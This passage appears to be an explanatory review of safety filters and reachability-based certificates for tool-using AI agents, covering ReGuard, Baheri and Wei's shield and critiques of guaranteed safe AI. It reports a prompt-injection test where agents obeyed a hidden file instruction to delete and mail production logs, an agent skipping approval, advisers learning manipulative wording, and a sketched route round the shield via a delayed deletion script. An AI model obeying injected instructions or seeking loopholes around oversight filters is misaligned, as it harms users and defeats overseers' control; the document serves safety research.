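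| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The guardrail in the first row also failed sometimes, probably because failure was unavoidable from some starting positions. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, and neither it nor GPT-4o was trained for the task, so these figures are weak evidence of what today's best models could do.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around three Llama agents of different sizes. It gave each agent the highest success rate of all the guardrails tested, without retraining. For comparison, they trained a monitor to recognise actions that would cause a crash in the next step. The monitor stopped the simulation whenever it raised an alarm. This produced the lowest failure rate, because a stopped simulation can't crash, but the agents reached the goal no more often than without the monitor.

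They also paired this monitor with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it was in control throughout. This hardly helped, because the monitor had been trained to detect the edge of the constraint set, and by the time it raised an alarm there it was too late to recover. A filter has to act earlier, at the edge of the safe set.

The shopping test is much weaker evidence. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with four or five for the untrained Llama models and seven for GPT-4o. A difference of two or three carts could easily be luck.

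### Why a learned value function is not a proof

Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, and their measurements show that ReGuard's value function can miss unsafe actions. When the fallback policy failed to keep the car safe after a proposed action, the value function had rated that action as safe 44 per cent of the time.

Yet it agreed almost perfectly with the better-informed guardrail about which states were recoverable. The value function overestimated what ReGuard's own fallback policy could do, and a filter must rely on the fallback policy it has. The rollout filter in Safety Gymnasium avoided this overestimate, but only because it could simulate its fallback policy before each action.

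Discounting can introduce an error even if training is perfect. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −0.1. With γ = 0.99, the formula above gives a positive value, meaning "safe", whenever the failure is more than ten steps away. The driving test used a variant that also requires the car to reach its goal, and in that variant discounting makes the filter more cautious. The shopping test lasted only five steps, but the error could affect an agent on a long task.

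Pandya and colleagues mention that engineers could still derive a statistical guarantee by testing the finished guardrail on random cases, but a new website or an attacker's instructions may not resemble those cases.

### A bound computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) takes the opposite approach and simplifies the state until a computer can calculate the risk. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*, such as "the agent can write to files" or "approval has arrived". The answers replace the whole transcript as the state, so four predicates give at most 16 states. The agent chooses from a short list of tool calls, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The filter, or *shield*, lists the calls permitted in each state.

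If the probabilities of each call's results are known, the computer can work backwards from the end of the task.

1. With no calls left, the risk is 1 in a state where the harm has occurred and 0 in every other state.
2. With one call left, each permitted call has an average risk, taken over the states it may lead to. The risk of the current state is the highest of these averages.
3. The computer repeats the second step until it reaches the full length of the task.

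Choosing the highest average each time makes the certificate cover every agent that obeys the shield, including one trying to cause harm. It therefore stays valid when a developer replaces the language model.

In practice, the probabilities have to come from logs of earlier tasks. For a call with m possible results and n logged uses, the errors in the estimated probabilities add up to at most

√((2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) × R/δ))

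Here R is the number of combinations of state and call, and the bound holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With two possible results, 100 combinations, δ = 0.05 and 4,000 logged uses of each combination, each estimate is off by at most 3.2 percentage points. With 100 uses of each, it could be off by 20 points. The software calculates the risk with the worst probabilities in this range, and if a call appears too rarely in the logs, it uses the worst result the engineer considers possible, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents.

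The analyst has to fix n before looking at the logs and discard any surplus records. An agent's choices depend on earlier results, so the number of records for a call depends on what those records contain.

The certificate contains two separate probabilities. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of the data sets that could have been collected would give a valid bound. The bound is on the probability of harm in a single task of limited length. An agent that used its full budget of 5 per cent would cause harm in one task in 20, so a company that runs thousands of tasks a day would need a far smaller budget.

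#### The tests

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a grid whose true probabilities they knew. It had 49 cells, with a forbidden block in the middle. From 12,000 logged episodes of up to 16 steps, their software built a shield and certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. They repeated the procedure with 100 new data sets at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified limit every time.

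Because of this caution, the shield forbade half of the available moves, about twice as many as it would have if the software could have used every record. With ten times as many episodes, the certified risk for the same shield was still 2.3 per cent.

The second environment imitates a file system. The logs came from 4,000 tasks by a competent scripted agent that never did harm. A simpler method, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The shield from Baheri and Wei's method forbade 4 of 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversary could do no harm. The shield's certified risk was also zero to two decimal places. This suggests that the protection came mostly from the engineer's knowledge of what each call can do rather than from the estimated probabilities.

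They then tested seven agents with this shield, six of them based on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 39 of each agent's 150 tasks, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7 per cent of its tasks. With the shield, none of the 1,050 tasks ended in harm. For a single agent, no harm in 150 tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 2 per cent.

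In these tests, the agents completed at least as many tasks with the shield as without it. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 55.3 per cent either way. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent with the shield, because after its premature request for write access was blocked, the model went back and obtained the approval it had skipped.

#### What the theorem assumes

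- The predicates and the chosen call determine the probabilities of the next state, and the rest of the transcript adds nothing.
- Harm can't be undone.
- HALT is available in every state where no harm has occurred, and it is safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.
- The engineer's list of possible results for each call is complete.

HALT plays the same role as standing still in front of the wall in predictive control. We can reasonably assume that halting is safe for many file operations. But stopping halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and an agent steering a car can't halt at all, which is why Pandya and colleagues wanted a fallback policy.

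### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes certificates of this kind for AI systems in general. In its scheme, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Baheri and Wei's method follows the same pattern on a very small scale, with a Markov chain as the world model, a list of unsafe states as the specification and the backward calculation as the verifier.

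Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it can protect people only as far as the symbols match the world. In his view, the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model or measure in enough detail. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, for instance, one would need a model of how it could affect any human body. He also doubts that AI will improve such models dramatically before the dangerous systems arrive.

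A world model doesn't have to be exact, though. The car's safe set allows for any gust up to a stated strength, and Baheri and Wei's calculation covers every set of probabilities consistent with the data. Dalrymple and his co-authors likewise describe their guarantees as relative to a world model. The disagreement is about how much of the world anyone can enclose in bounds that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. The file-system test supports the proposal for an agent with a few tools, but it provides no evidence about Dickson's hardest cases.

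### States the agent can't see

A safe set is a set of states, but an agent often has to estimate the state from its observations. The standard remedy is to choose actions that are safe in every state that fits those observations. If a car is moving at 20 m/s and the distance to a wall is known only to be between 26 and 30 m, its controller must assume the distance is 26 m.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that one internal state may correspond to several states of the world, but their main equations use a single estimate. Their experiments don't test whether a single estimate is enough, because little is hidden from the agent. The driving prompt gives the distances to the obstacles and the edges of the track, and the shopping prompt lists the contents of the cart.

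Baheri and Wei use a statistical test to check whether the predicates leave out information. If the previous state helps to predict the next one, something is missing. When they deleted the predicate about approval, the test detected the gap in four of the seven cases with enough data. Passing the test doesn't prove that a set of predicates is adequate.

If hidden history shifts the probabilities of the next state by a total of η, the certified risk can rise by up to η/2 for each call in the task. Over ten calls, a shift of 0.01 is enough to use up a risk budget of 5 per cent. The largest shift measured in the file system was 0.08, but chance alone could have produced 0.20 with that amount of data, so a real shift of 0.08 would have gone unnoticed. Over ten calls, a shift of that size could add up to 40 percentage points to the certified risk.

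### People as part of the system

Engineers can measure how strong wind gusts get, but they have no comparable limits for what a person will do after reading a message. Bajcsy and Fisac propose that a language model predict the range of plausible responses, and that the filter guard against the worst response in that range. The guarantee fails if a person responds in a way the range left out, but if the range is too wide, no reply counts as safe, because a child might put metal in the microwave whatever the chatbot says.

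In another version of the driving test, Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard only advise a driver, played by another language model. The advice cut the driver's failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. A second simulated driver did the opposite of what it was told unless the advice sounded urgent, and its failure rate fell only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice and, for the second driver, the fact that the driver followed only urgent-sounding advice, both of which a real assistant would have to work out itself.

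This experiment also illustrates the risk that an adviser trained on outcomes learns whatever wording gets people to comply, whether or not it is true. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could use methods like theirs to build systems that manipulate their users.

Baheri and Wei mostly leave people out of the model. They assume that handing over to a person is safe, and they exclude environments that, like people, adapt to the agent. The restriction is sensible for an agent that tidies files, but it rules out agents that negotiate, give advice or sell things. This is the most serious of the three objections, because neither guardrail paper offers a tested way to set the bounds.

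### Harms left off the list

A certificate covers only the harms that someone has specified. The shopping guardrail's specification requires a total below $50 but doesn't include which items the customer wanted, so an empty cart satisfies it.

The file-system test has a more serious gap. Baheri and Wei count two sequences as harmful. In one, the agent gains write access to the production directory before approval and then writes or deletes there. In the other, it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. An agent could therefore read a confidential file and mail it to a stranger without affecting the certificate. An engineer could add a predicate for this sequence, but would have to anticipate it first.

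Experiments rarely reveal such gaps, because researchers usually score results with the same definition of harm they used to build the filter. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to text generation. Its filter estimates from a model's internal state whether the text will be harmful, and if so nudges that state towards a safer continuation. A single classifier, trained on tweets to detect offensive language, both defines which texts count as harmful and measures how many of the corrected texts are safe. Polite instructions for poisoning someone might therefore pass both the filter and the evaluation.

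Bajcsy and Fisac suggest drawing the list from several sources, including society's rules, common sense extracted from language models, direct feedback from users, and needs the system infers from a person's behaviour. For example, they gave GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn in a microwave, and it generated a warning that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They present this as anecdotal evidence. Using more sources makes an omission less likely, but a language model's output about what is harmful is a learned estimate, so a proof that relies on it is only as reliable as the model.

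### The same objective behind the filter

A filter limits what an agent does without changing what it is trying to achieve. Baheri and Wei note that their shield constrains only the calls that are executed. In Bajcsy and Fisac's terms, the shield protects needs but does not affect values. In all 39 attacked tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model still proposed the deletion specified in the hidden instruction, and the shield blocked it each time.

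As long as the assumptions hold, the agent's objective doesn't matter for safety, because the bound covers even an agent that seeks out harm. The objective matters when the model of the environment has a gap. A gust of wind would cause a failure through that gap only by chance, but an agent that gains from a forbidden result may search for a permitted route to it. Suppose the predicates record only delete calls, and the agent can write files that the computer runs automatically. The agent could then write a script that deletes the logs an hour later, and the shield would allow it. The developer can replace the agent with a more capable model without recomputing the certificate, but the new model may be better at finding such routes.
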